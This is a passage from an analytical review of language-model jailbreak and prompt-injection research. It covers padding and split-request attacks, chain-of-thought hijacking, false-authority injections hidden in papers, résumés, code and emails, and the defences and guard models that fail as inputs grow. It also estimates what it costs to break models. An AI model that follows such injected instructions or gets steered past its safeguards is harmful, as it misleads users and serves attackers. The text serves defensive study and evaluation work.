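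The size of the fall in Grok's refusal rate is unclear. The paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, while the main text says the rate halved. The attacker gained little, because by then the agent could no longer complete even harmless tasks. Only DeepSeek became slightly more useful for harmful tasks, with up to 50,000 tokens of padding. GPT-4.1 nano's extra refusals may not reflect better safety, because Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered them.

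Most of these tests placed the padding after the task, which worked best for Shah and colleagues. In agents, this also reduced ability faster than placing the padding before the task. An agent must keep referring to its instructions over many steps, while a chatbot only has to write one answer. Some agents refused only after using a tool, and Grok did this more often as the padding grew. A late refusal may not prevent harm if the agent has already sent a message or retrieved private data.

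*BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests newer models in long runs with tools and measures how often an agent that has refused a dangerous request later carries it out under continued pressure. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and at most 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Because the test combines long runs with continued pressure, it can't show which of the two caused the higher rates.

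### Plain padding on newer models

In *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) repeated a version of the padding attack on 15 models, most of them from 2025. They inserted each of 100 harmful requests at a random point in the text of old books and asked the model to act on it. On average, the models responded safely to 100% of requests without the book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens of it and 95% with 64,000. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100% throughout.

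This test was easier for the models to pass than the original. The books had nothing to do with the requests, the requests seldom came first, and an answer counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest score for harm. Each model got only one try per request, so the results are weak evidence of what an attacker who keeps trying could achieve.

Even so, the attack worked on Gemini 3 Flash, whose safe responses fell from 100% to 72% with 16,000 tokens and to 55% with 64,000. Padding is most valuable in a case like this, where no plain request had succeeded. At the price of Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest current Gemini model in the earlier price comparison, 64,000 tokens of input cost about 10 cents. At a 45% success rate, each success would cost about 21 cents, excluding the cost of the answers.

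Fu and colleagues focused mainly on another attack, which splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and scatters them through a long text. The request becomes apparent only when the model combines the pieces. This worked much better than plain padding. Splitting alone lowered the average share of safe responses from 100% to 55%, and adding 64,000 tokens of surrounding text lowered it further to 42%.

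Relevance had the opposite effect here. At 64,000 tokens, text about the same subject made the responses of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b 32 points safer than unrelated books did. The position of the pieces made little difference. Related text may help a model recognize the purpose of the pieces, but the purpose of a request in plain words is already clear.

### More reasoning and more training

Fu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-oss-120b resisted the split requests better when it reasoned for longer. With 64,000 tokens of surrounding text, it responded safely 12% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting, 40% at the middle one and 63% at the highest. Attack success therefore fell from 88% to 37% without any change to the model. The model already handled 98% of plain requests in the same text safely, which left almost no room for improvement on those.

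Across all lengths, the model used about 50 tokens of reasoning at the lowest setting and 599 at the highest. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the extra reasoning costs about 2 cents, compared with 51 cents for the 64,000 tokens of input. The cost per success would rise from about 58 cents to $1.45, mostly because more attempts fail. That increase is modest for an attacker who wants something valuable. If the provider uses the highest setting for everyone, honest users also pay for the extra reasoning.

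Longer reasoning can also weaken a model's safeguards when the attacker controls what it reasons about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) got models to work through long harmless puzzles before they reached a harmful request. The attack succeeded on 94 to 100% of 100 HarmBench requests against Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Another language model refined the prompts after each failure, so length was not the only reason the attack succeeded.

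On GPT-5 mini, the reasoning setting made no clear difference. The attack worked on 72% of 50 requests at the minimal setting, 76% at low and 68% at high. Zhao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-14B, an open model, and found a pattern of internal activity that controls its refusals. When they removed the pattern, attack success rose from 11% to 91%. The pattern weakened as harmless reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. Because the model in effect writes its own padding, the attacker pays the output price for it, so 10,000 tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost 40 cents instead of 8.

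The two results are compatible. GPT-oss-120b used its extra reasoning to work out what the pieces of a request meant, while the puzzles drew the other models' attention away from the request. A provider that relies on reasoning as a defence would have to make sure the model spends some of that reasoning on whether to comply, however much else the prompt asks it to do.

Training on long prompts is another option. A separate paper also called *LongSafety* (2024) fine-tuned open models on such prompts, after which they matched or beat commercial models on a multiple-choice safety test. Half of the test's ten tasks also appeared in the training data, and the test cut every prompt to at most 32,000 tokens, about 3% of a million-token window.

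## Experiments with instructions buried in long documents, and the filters that look for them

Unlike a jailbreaker who pads a prompt, an attacker who buries an injection in someone else's document pays nothing for the extra length. That length might help the attacker by hiding the injection from the defences meant to stop it, or hurt the attacker by hiding it from the model, which would then never act on it.

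### Simple attacks on office work

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers four tasks in which a model reads a long document and reports on it: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change, and summarising an email thread. GPT-5 wrote 100 documents for each task, and the researchers added real papers, résumés, code and emails. The inputs ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, whereas most earlier prompt-injection benchmarks used a few hundred at most. The goal of each injection was to get a paper a score of 8 or 9 out of 9, a candidate shortlisted, a code change approved, or a link inserted into the summary.

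The most successful simple attack was a message that claimed to come from someone in authority, such as the organisers of a conference. On GPT-5.6, it succeeded 61% of the time on average across the four jobs. Without any injection, the model gave the answer the attacker wanted 8% of the time, because some candidates are qualified and some code deserves approval. The attack succeeded more often on the older models, averaging 79% on GPT-4o and 83% on GPT-4.1.

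Older attacks were much less effective on some tasks. One that combined a claim that the task was complete with an instruction to ignore previous instructions got the attacker's link into only 3% of GPT-4o's email summaries and 2% of GPT-4.1's, compared with 69% and 68% for the false claim of authority. These models had apparently learned to resist familiar attack wording more than instructions in documents generally.

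The attacks also take little effort to develop. Liu and colleagues compared them with GCG, an automated search that needs access to the model's internals and adjusts the injected text over many rounds. On Llama 3.1 8B, a reusable phrase found this way did no better than the false claim of authority. Running a new search for each document raised the success rate from 70% to 81% on emails and from 87% to 92% on code. Against an undefended model, the fixed cost F in the break-even formula can therefore be little more than the time it takes to write a paragraph.

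The results held up on most of the real documents. The researchers took 100 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected and added one sentence asking for a high score, as some authors have actually done. The model gave 85 of them an 8 or 9, compared with two without the sentence. The exception was real résumés, on which the best simple attack succeeded only 42% of the time.

### One paper at three lengths

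The most informative test used the same attack, model and paper throughout and varied only how much of the paper the model read. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with no defence and with each of three defences. SecInfer has the model reason towards an answer in several ways. PromptLocate uses a detector to decide whether a text contains an injection and, if so, finds and deletes it. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ignore instructions in the material it reads.

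| Text the model read | No defence | SecInfer | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 91% | 45% | 78% |

The undefended model was already so easy to attack with an abstract alone that a longer document could make it only slightly easier. Length mattered because it made the defences less effective. MetaSecAlign stopped every attack in an abstract but fewer than a quarter in a full paper, although the attacker did nothing differently.

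The true effect may be even larger. Every figure in the full-paper row equals the average of the paper's main results over all four jobs, so the row probably doesn't describe paper review alone. For paper review, the success rates in the main results are 100% against MetaSecAlign and 56% against PromptLocate. The undefended rates for emails and code in the main results are higher than those reported elsewhere for the same model, and they match those of another model, Qwen3-8B. Neither discrepancy changes the direction of the result.

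On three older benchmarks with short inputs, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against all three defences. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference from the new test to length. This fits the results for MetaSecAlign, but not for SecInfer, which failed 92% of the time when the input was only an abstract. Something else about the new test, such as the task or the wording of the attack, must have caused those failures. A gap between a short benchmark and a long one therefore proves little about the effect of length unless someone also varies the length within a single test.

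Liu and colleagues suggest that length might weaken a defence because the harmless text dilutes whatever signal the defence relies on, or because it changes the position of the injection relative to the user's instructions. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations. They also caution that the larger, 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign may do better.

*SecPO* (2026) reports a newer training method that cut attack success on Qwen3.6-27B by about a factor of ten and made the remaining attacks harder to find. Those attacks resembled social engineering. In 75 of the 140 successful ones, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user had little reason to suspect anything. LongPIBench predates the method, so it doesn't show how well the method works as documents get longer.

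### Does length hide the instruction from the model too?

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) built a second controlled test in *MINE*. They started with 694 questions, each paired with a short passage containing the answer, and had a language model expand each passage with more text on the same subject. The expanded passages averaged 4,032 words, or about 5,400 tokens, compared with 100 to 300 words in earlier tests of this kind.

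At the lengths tested, undefended models followed injections about as often in long documents as in short ones. Averaged over five attacks, the success rate in the longer versions stayed at 87% on Llama 3.2 3B, rose from 70% to 76% on Llama 3.1 70B and fell from 76% to 73% on Qwen3 30B.

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models often make the worst use of information in the middle of a long input, which suggested that they might not follow instructions buried there. Early work on injections gave this idea mixed support. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024) placed an injection at each of the 15 gaps between 16 retrieved passages. Mistral 7B leaked the most text when the injection was near either end and the least when it was in between. But *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (2023) found that the less robust models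 did worse the later the injection came.

LongPIBench's results fit the second pattern better. In code review, the attack succeeded 53% of the time when the instruction was on the first line, 85% in the middle and 87% on the last line. In paper review, it succeeded 92% of the time at the front and 100% elsewhere. Position made no difference for résumés, and the differences for emails were within the margin of error. The middle of a document was therefore no safer than the end. By contrast, Shah and colleagues had mostly found that harmful requests written by users themselves worked best at the start.

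Studies of ordinary tasks may explain why the middle offers so little protection. *HELMET* (2024) tested recall in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models favoured the most recent text. In long inputs, they often remembered the middle better than the start. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) found no penalty for the middle in prompts of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, though an exploratory test suggested that one appears in longer prompts. Wang and colleagues found that when an agent summarised its history, the summary kept a constraint more often the later the constraint appeared. If the same is true of injections, later ones would also be more likely to survive summarisation.

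Length sometimes protects a model by accident, though a larger context window removes this protection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on injections from real web pages. Some versions of the pages were too long for some models' context windows, so those models failed to produce a usable answer and the attack failed too.

The kind of task can matter far more than position. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) put injections at random places in documents of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Undefended GPT-5 followed at most 13% of them when it answered questions, wrote summaries or searched for a passage, but 68% when it completed code. These injection tests all stop at tens of thousands of tokens, so a model might still miss an instruction buried in a document that fills a million-token window.

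### Defences that survive longer documents

Phan and colleagues also ran their paired test with several defences in place. The table gives average attack success on Llama 3.1 70B.

| Defence | Short passages | Long passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 76% |
| Warning before the document | 43% | 81% |
| RAGDefender | 52% | 81% |
| User's instruction repeated after the document | 29% | 25% |
| MELON | 14% | 11% |
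| MINE | 0.6% | 0.4% |

A warning before the document helped in short passages but not in long ones. Repeating the user's instruction after the document worked about equally well at both lengths. This resembles the results for many-shot prompting, where a refusal placed just before the answer worked far better than one at the start. But how well repetition works depends on the attack. In LongPIBench, the false claim of authority succeeded despite the repetition 90% of the time, even in an abstract.

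RAGDefender groups passages by similarity and discards suspicious groups. This became harder as the number of passages grew. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's task and looks for behaviour that stays the same. MELON stopped most attacks at both lengths, but with it the model answered only 30% of questions correctly in the short passages and 23% in the long ones, fewer than with no defence.

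MINE, the researchers' own method, doesn't look for attacks at all. It keeps the passages that best fit the user's question and throws the rest away. An instruction to write a shoe advertisement has little to do with a question about an architect, so MINE drops it without having to recognise it as an attack. The method converts the question and each passage into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and looks for the set of passages with the highest value of

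−½ × log(1 − s²) − α × V

Here s is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen passages, and V is how widely those passages differ from one another. The first term rewards relevance and the second penalises outliers. The researchers set α to 0.4. When they dropped the second term and kept the passages most similar to the question, attacks on the short versions succeeded 7.6% of the time instead of 0.6%.

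MINE also saves tokens, because the main model reads only the 40 best passages of a long document. Without an attack, MINE took 0.78 seconds per question on the long versions, compared with 1.13 seconds when the application repeated the user's instruction.

An attacker who knew how MINE worked and how it was configured succeeded 4.8% of the time in short passages and 23.2% in long ones, while the share of correct answers fell from 85% to 65%. Attacks designed around a defence can therefore reveal a weakness to length that standard attacks don't. MINE suits questions whose answer lies in a few sentences, but a model that reviews a whole paper can't discard most of it, and an injection that praises the paper is on topic.

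PISanitizer screens a document for injected instructions before the main model sees it. The system tells a small model to follow any instructions in the document, measures which words that model attends to as it begins its answer, and deletes the group of words that stands out. This makes more compelling injections easier to find. Llama 3.1 8B followed a standard attack in 27 to 97% of cases without the defence, depending on the task, and in 1% or less with it. Six attacks designed to defeat PISanitizer succeeded at most 4% of the time.

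The defence deleted less than one token on average from clean documents and raised the total time per task from 9.6 to 10.1 seconds. PromptLocate also stopped nearly all the attacks in these tests, but it took 761 seconds on clean documents and deleted so much legitimate text that accuracy on a passage-finding task fell from 100% to 27%.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to agents. When an agent proposes an action, the system traces which passages influenced that action and uses a second model to check only those passages. On the same six collections of long documents that Geng and colleagues used, attacks succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with up to 89% without a defence. LongPIBench covers neither system, so there is no direct comparison on its tasks, although Jinyuan Jia worked on all three projects.

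PISanitizer and AgentWatcher both reduce a long document to the few words that matter before assessing it. This may be why they work at lengths where other defences fail, but neither project lengthened a single document step by step as Liu and colleagues did.

### What guard models miss

Guard models usually look for harmful content, such as a request for help with a weapon, rather than hidden instructions, but they have the same difficulty with length. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guard models in *LongGuard*, counting two twice because each has a strict and a lenient setting. They placed short safe or unsafe texts inside harmless Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words, or roughly 340 to 44,000 tokens.

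Average recall, the share of unsafe inputs that the guards flagged, fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. On average, the guards' treatment of safe inputs hardly changed. The table shows how much individual guards differed.

| Guard model | Recall at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92% | 87% | 50% |
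| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard also did well in the AgentWatcher tests, where it kept the success rate of one of two attacks on long documents to 2% or less. Its size may partly explain this, since it is the largest of these guards. Reasoning before deciding isn't enough on its own, because two smaller guards that do so, GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning, lost 44 and 63 percentage points of recall.

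To separate length from dilution, Chen, Wu and Hu also filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe text. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from the shrinking share of unsafe text rather than from length itself. This fits measurements inside six of the guards, whose attention to the unsafe text fell by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew. When the researchers masked everything except the unsafe text in the longer inputs, recall rose from 48% to 70%.

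They tried two fixes that need no further training. One cuts the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, screens each piece separately and flags the whole input if any piece looks unsafe. The other strengthens the parts of the guard that focus on unsafe text, which requires access to the guard's internals. The table gives averages for six guards. The first two rows use many-shot prompts and Shah and colleagues' padded requests.

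| Measure | No repair | Screening in pieces | Stronger attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot prompts flagged | 74% | 100% | 80% |
| Padded requests flagged | 65% | 81% | 75% |
| Harmless inputs flagged | 17% | 29% | 22% |
| Tokens processed, at 32,768 words | 1 | 2.9 times | 1.8 times |

Screening inputs in pieces caught every many-shot prompt, which is not very surprising because the guard needs to detect only one of the harmful examples. Two guards that already handled long inputs well improved little or not at all.

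The extra tokens are affordable. If a guard cost as little to run as GPT-6 Luna, at 10 cents per million tokens, screening a million-token input in pieces would cost about 30 cents, compared with $8 for Claude Fable 5.2 to read it. False alarms are likely to cost the defender much more than the extra tokens.

### False alarms when a filter screens in pieces

Suppose a filter wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability q, and a document contains N pieces. If the errors are independent, the chance that the filter flags a harmless document takes the same form as an attacker's chance of success in N tries:

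1 − (1 − q)^N

A filter that checks a million-token input in pieces of 512 tokens has to check 1,954 pieces. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per piece, it flags about 86% of harmless inputs (1 − 0.999^1954).

| Length of harmless input | Pieces | Flagged if q = 0.1% | Flagged if q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 8 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 128,000 tokens | 250 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 1,954 | 86% | 18% |

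To flag only 1% of harmless million-token inputs, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one in 194,000 pieces. The AgentWatcher researchers point out that fixed pieces can also cut an injection in two. Overlapping the pieces by half would avoid most such cuts, but it would double the number of pieces and raise the 86% false-alarm rate to 98%.

Existing detectors are far from accurate enough. Liu and colleagues tested nine built specifically to find injections, first on whole documents. Two flagged every harmless document, and two others missed every injection. PIShield raised no false alarms on 400 harmless documents but missed between 13% and 85% of injections, depending on the task. Geng and colleagues tested three detectors. Two flagged every harmless document, and the third missed between half and nearly all of the injections.

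Liu and colleagues then cut the documents into pieces. With smaller pieces, most detectors missed fewer injections but raised many more false alarms, and no detector balanced the two well at any size. The formula predicts the rise in false alarms. Cutting also doesn't help a detector that already flags everything.

The 86% figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, and real errors tend to cluster. A filter that wrongly flags one page of a toxicology textbook will probably flag other pages too, while it may flag nothing in an entire cookbook. Suppose all the errors occur in a tenth of documents, where the filter wrongly flags 1% of pieces. The average rate is still 0.1% per piece, but the filter now flags only about 10% of harmless million-token inputs. However, the errors would repeatedly affect the same people, such as toxicologists, who would find almost every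 long document blocked.

LongGuard's figures show how much the clustering of errors can limit false alarms on long inputs. The six guards flagged 14% of harmless inputs made of one 512-word piece and 35% of those made of 64 such pieces. If errors had been independent across pieces, a 14% rate per piece would have caused false alarms on practically every 64-piece input.

However, that comparison makes long inputs look safer than they are. The short safe texts came from safety benchmarks, some of which deliberately include harmless questions that sound dangerous. The researchers had also checked the surrounding Wikipedia text with several guards and removed any passage that even one of them flagged. Most pieces of a long input were therefore unusually unlikely to cause a false alarm, and ordinary web pages or emails would probably cause more.

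The false alarm rate was also still climbing at 64 pieces, after rising by about five percentage points between 32 and 64. A million tokens would make about 1,465 pieces of this size. If the rate kept rising by five points with each doubling, the guards would flag about 58% of harmless million-token inputs. If each additional piece instead carried the same risk as those between 32 and 64, they would flag about 98%. Even with clustered errors, these guards would be hard to use on a full window.

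How much a filter's errors cluster depends on what fills the window. A long book usually has one author and one subject, so its pieces are likely to be all easy or all hard for the filter. An agent that has read 400 web pages on different sites holds much more varied text, so the filter's errors should be closer to independent. Agents are also the systems most exposed to strangers' text, so the pessimistic figure may apply to the systems that most need screening.

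An alarm is less likely to be real when attacks are rare. If one document in a thousand contains an injection and the filter flags 10% of harmless ones, reviewers will see about 100 false alarms for every real one and may soon stop checking carefully.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the application responds. At 0.1% per piece, a harmless million-token input triggers about two false alarms on average. If the application rejects the whole input, the user loses all million tokens. If it deletes only the flagged pieces, as PISanitizer does with the words it suspects, the user loses about 1,000 tokens, or 0.1% of the input. A summary would rarely suffer from that, but a contract might lose an important clause. Code is also sensitive to deletions. In Geng and colleagues' tests, PISanitizer stopped the standard attack on code completion entirely, but the quality score still fell from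 0.42 to 0.37, probably because it also deleted some legitimate code.

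## Measurements of what it costs to break a model

Researchers usually report the share of harmful requests that an attack gets through within a fixed number of tries. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) illustrates how this measure can hide differences in effort, using the example of two models asked for a defamatory article, one of which complies on the first try and the other on the tenth. A test that allows ten tries scores both at 100%, although the second attack takes ten times as much effort.

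Success rates for a single attempt have a similar problem. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, puts the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 71 to break Astra's safeguards and 18 to break Neon's. But the attempts include both single messages and whole conversations, which can differ greatly in price.

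### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured effort in FLOPs, or basic arithmetic operations. A model with N parameters, the numbers set during training, needs about 2 × N × L FLOPs to process L tokens. They ran three attacks on ten open models, with up to ten steps for each of 200 HarmBench requests. After each step, a separate judge model classified the attack as a success or failure.

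The cheapest attack, JailBroken, puts the request into one of eight ready-made templates, such as a role-play. One step costs

2 × N × L(answer) + judge

PAIR adds the cost of the model that rewrites the request. GCG, the automated search that needs access to the model's internals, tests 128 small changes to a string of text at every step, so it costs far more:

(128 + 3) × 2 × N × L(prompt) + 2 × N × L(answer) + judge

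The 3 covers the calculation that suggests which changes to test.

The researchers then plotted risk, the share of requests broken so far, against the average computation spent per request. Their main measure is the computation at which risk first reaches 50%, which the table gives in TFLOPs (trillions of operations). "Not reached" means only that risk didn't reach 50% within ten steps.

| Model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
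|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

Increasing the model's size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the cost of attacking it with GCG 20-fold, but the cost of attacking it with templates only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against expensive attacks but poorly against cheap ones.

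Much of this difference comes from how compute is counted. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes about 15 times as much compute, even if the attack needs no more steps. Actual resistance explains only the remaining factor of about 1.3. With templates, the judge probably accounts for most of the compute, and it uses the same amount whatever the size of the target. The success rates after ten steps are better evidence that size helps against GCG. Between the smaller and larger models, they fell from 99% to 73% with GCG, but only from 99% to 94% with templates.

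The absolute figures are also doubtful. By the researchers' own formula and the lengths they report, a single call to the judge would take about 32 TFLOPs, more than most of the totals they give for templates. Their computing times give a better idea of scale. Running one attack on 200 requests took half an hour to an hour on one graphics processor with templates or PAIR, and 3 to 10 hours with GCG. If the processor rents for $1 an hour, attacking these small models costs at most half a cent per request with templates or PAIR, and 1.5 to 5 cents with GCG.

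### What safety training did to the cost

Comparing models of equal size avoids the problem with counting. Qwen3 4B SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety. The extra training raised the compute needed for templates by 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, and for PAIR by 43%. But it lowered the compute needed for GCG. The original model never reached 50% risk under GCG, while the safety-trained one reached it at 189 TFLOPs, and GCG's success rate after ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because SafeRL's training used attacks in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings that look nothing like it.

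The gains also varied by subject. Breaking SafeRL with templates took about five times as much computation for harassment, the best-protected category, as for cybercrime, the least protected. For cybercrime and illegal activities, an attacker got more successes per unit of computation from SafeRL than from the original model.

Training for other purposes can undo some of the protection. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, is available in versions from each stage of its training. Template attacks needed 9.2 TFLOPs to succeed on half the requests before the later stages, and 52.4 after the first of them, in which the model learned from examples of good answers. The figure then fell to 40.9 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 25.7 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The last two stages removed about 60% of the first stage's gain.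 A developer who measures robustness halfway through training may therefore overestimate how robust the finished model is.

Attackers can also save computation by searching for attack strings on a small model and using them on a larger one. Strings that GCG found on Qwen2.5 0.5B succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B. More searching on the small model didn't raise that share much, which limits the method.

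### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured the cost of attacking commercial models in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* starts from 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques include invented personas, false claims of authority and encoded text. FAR.AI randomly drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, put together another 500 by hand.

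The team tested these 1,500 variants on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, it did this in three stages:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A variant that passed all three stages for a given model and domain counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. Automated judges scored the answers for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. They missed 24% of the successes identified by human reviewers and counted 2% of the failures as successes, so FAR.AI probably found more jailbreaks than it counted. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

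The headline price is the money spent on random search against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Random search found 63 for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts Grok's price in the cyber domain alone at $24. The post cautions that these figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and aren't market prices.

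A skilled red-teamer can lower the price further. Of the 500 variants made by hand, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 (46%) were for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random variants. If each handmade variant had cost as much to test as a random one, a jailbreak would have cost about $5 for Grok and $11 for Gemini, excluding the red-teamer's time.

Dividing spending by jailbreaks found doesn't quite describe a real attacker, who may need only one and wants to be sure that it works. FAR.AI therefore also estimated the cost to someone who goes through the candidates one at a time:

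cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates until one works × redundancy

This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half. He tests the survivors on 103 requests, the number needed to distinguish with reasonable confidence between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75%. The last factor raises the estimate when the working jailbreaks are near-copies, since the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find. FAR.AI also estimated the cost to a less careful attacker, who tests every candidate on all 103 requests.

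| Method of calculation | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | None found |
| One at a time, with a quick screen | $102–206 | $307–581 | Over $14,200 |
| One at a time, full test for all | $719–954 | $1,900–6,200 | Over $14,200 |

The ranges in the table cover the four domains in which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini. It found none for any model in biology.

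FAR.AI says that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold, but it compares $58 from one calculation with $14,200 from another. When both costs come from the quick screen, the gap is 69- to 139-fold for Grok and 24- to 46-fold for Gemini. When both come from the full test, the gap is at most 20-fold for Grok and 2- to 7-fold for Gemini. The models rank in the same order either way, and that order is better supported than the size of the gaps.

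### What the $14,200 figure means

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had no price to report for them. It calculated a lower bound instead. If a share p of all candidates works, the chance that n random candidates all fail is

(1 − p)^n

The chance that n randomly chosen candidates all fail falls to 5% when the fraction that work, p, is about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of candidates work, and that an attacker would have to test at least 333 on average to find one. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing a candidate gives a lower bound on the average cost of a successful attack. The bound doesn't show that a jailbreak exists at $14,200 or any other price, or that few combinations work, since 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000.

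The dollar amount is also rough. FAR.AI gives the same bound for Grok and Gemini in biology as for Claude and GPT in every domain, although the price of an attempt depends on the model. It also gives the same bound with and without the quick screen, but by the formula, the screen should save most of the cost when hardly any candidates pass it. If $14,200 is the bound for an attacker who runs all 103 tests on every candidate, the bound for one who stops after eight tests would be about $1,100.

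FAR.AI's biggest omission was adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's answers. Each one requires its own search against the live model, and running them on so many variants would have cost too much. They can work especially well on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The bound therefore applies only to attackers who use fixed prompts of the kind FAR.AI tested, and an adaptive attack might cost more or less.

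One case suggests that the difference matters. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026, the red team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours. The model was probably GPT-5.5. About a month later, FAR.AI used fixed attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. But the two results don't contradict each other, because getting some hacking tips is easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

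At the other extreme, an attacker may not need to search at all. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested. F in the break-even condition is then close to zero, and the attacker pays little more than the price of the tokens.

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models came out, but in November 2026 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave the July figures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released successors to the models it covers, which could cost more or less to break. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks found in biology using hand-made variants fell from ten to none, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

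### Expert hours

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the time needed to jailbreak them for biological misuse rose 40-fold. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the same work, reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. AISI has nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

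At an assumed $100 an hour, the cost of finding a jailbreak rose from about $17 to $700. Spread over 10,000 uses, $700 comes to 7 cents per use.

The time needed to break a model also depends on the subject. On one model, AISI needed about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. According to the talk, the improvements came from companies' targeted investment in separate classifiers and additional training, rather than from the models becoming more capable. Ehghaghi and colleagues likewise found that protection varied by subject in a much smaller model.

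An inexperienced criminal would take longer than AISI to break a model, or fail altogether, because AISI's experts attack models for a living and have tools they developed on earlier ones. But the criminal can also wait for someone else to publish a method.

### Bounties as prices

Some companies offer a reward to anyone who breaks their safeguards and tells them how. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could, by itself, get GPT-5 to answer all ten of the programme's questions on biological and chemical dangers. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same $25,000 for a prompt that worked on five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6, and made the programme ongoing.

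A bounty shows what the company will pay to learn of a jailbreak, which can be far more than the jailbreak costs to find. At $100 an hour, $50,000 would pay for 500 hours of work, about 70 times as long as AISI needed to jailbreak the harder of the two models it tested. The company may also raise the reward to attract more people.

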